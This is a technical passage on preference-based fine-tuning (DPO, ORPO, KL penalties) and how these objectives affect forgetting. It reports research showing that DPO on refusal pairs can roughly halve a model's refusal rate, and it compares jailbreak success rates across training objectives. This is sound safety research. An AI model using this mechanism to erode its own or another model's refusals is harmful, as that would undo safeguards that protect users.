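$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. A larger $\beta$ generally keeps the model closer to $\pi_0$. DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT in the CapTrack experiments, but its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. It can fall while both become less likely.

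Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. Then $m$ rises from 0 to 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the preferred response has become about seven times less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. That case was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same word. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

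Their explanation uses the vector that the model stores for each word. A DPO step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, and every word whose vector points that way gains. Take invented vectors of (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never", where the first number says how affirmative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0). Moving in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. (This leaves out changes to the vectors themselves.)

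The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of several harmful requests, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were already refusals. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the harmful requests, down from 74.4%.

To find the pairs responsible, they compare the model's internal states while it processes the two responses. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of those states over all tokens, the score is

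$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly and that training on the pair is likely to cause displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the drop in refusal rate, but the improvement was smaller.

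DPO can also reduce general ability. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a public dataset of preferences for harmless responses. Its average score on five general tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, fell by 5.4 points. When they used only 5% of the pairs, chosen to avoid large differences between the two responses in length or in probability under the starting model, the average fell by 0.9 points. With a random 5% it fell by 1.1 points, so most of the protection in this case came from training on less data. The selection mainly helped the model learn the preferences, where it gained 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the random pairs.

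### Six objectives on the same task

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives with the same models, tasks and LoRA settings:

- SFT.
- DPO.
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.
- SFT with a KL penalty.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to being asked for it.

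The capability scores come from the task being trained, not from general tests. After 800,000 tokens of training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 73.5% of the problems with inoculation prompting and 60.0% with ORPO. Inoculation prompting stayed close to SFT, while the KL penalty gave smaller gains. ORPO also lagged after 25,000 to 100,000 tokens of training. A developer who chose ORPO for its safety results would therefore get lower accuracy in mathematics.

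Those safety results concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The study concludes that ORPO and the KL penalty substantially limit how much more vulnerable a model becomes with longer training. Averaged over all amounts of training on GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest jailbreak success rate, at 6.8%, but the KL penalty had the highest, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for SFT. On the other three datasets, the six objectives had success rates too close to distinguish. The evidence for the KL penalty comes from the longest runs and from personality questions, where it and ORPO showed no measurable shift towards narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic answers.

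The comparison is also not fully controlled, because DPO and ORPO trained on unsafe rejected responses and SFT did not. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, which in the earlier example would let the new token reach a probability of 0.999. (That example uses KL in the opposite direction, but a coefficient this small would have little effect in either direction.) The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward movement away from the starting model. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reusing the method should check the code.

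### When the loss and the measure overlap

A KL penalty directly limits changes in the probabilities that likelihood measures use. Suppose the penalty holds the KL divergence from the starting model to 0.02 on questions like those in the retention test. If the starting model gave a correct answer a probability of 0.70, that probability can't fall below about 0.60, and its NLL can't rise by more than 0.15. A small rise in NLL then shows mainly that the penalty kept the model close to the starting model on that kind of prompt.

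Users may still notice changes, because small differences add up over a long reply. A KL divergence of 0.02 per token comes to 10 over 500 tokens, which is enough for a very different answer. The penalty also applies only to saved text, while in use the model continues from its own output, which may soon differ from the text the penalty covered.

In the InstructReplay experiments with the penalty on the new answers, MMLU accuracy, which was scored from the probabilities of the options, rose by 0.1 points, while IFEval, which scores written answers, fell by 43.3. MMLU also barely changed after plain SFT, so this difference shows that the test was insensitive rather than that the penalty inflated its score. The full InstructReplay method did well on written answers too, so a penalty in the right place can bring real benefits. Nobody has established how much likelihood measures exaggerate those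 benefits.

Other losses also overlap with the measures used to evaluate them. Kim and colleagues measure alignment by how often the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which is close to what DPO trains. This score can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. By contrast, NLL may make a model trained with the $1-p$ loss look worse than its answers are. That loss is lower for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on two tokens than for 0.45 on each, because the average probability is higher, although the mean NLL is 2.31 instead of 0.80.

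An independent test would compare the penalised model with the best alternative, such as SFT at a lower learning rate, after tuning both to the same score on the new task. Both models would write full replies to prompts that resemble neither the new data nor the replayed text. If the replay covered mathematics and code, the test could use long documents, refusals and everyday advice. Programs would grade the replies that can be checked automatically, and people who don't know which model wrote each reply would grade the rest. If one model succeeds and the other fails on 20% of the prompts, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,700 prompts. If the penalised model has the better NLL but no lead in the graded replies, it has no demonstrated benefit for users, and the developer can choose whichever method is cheaper.
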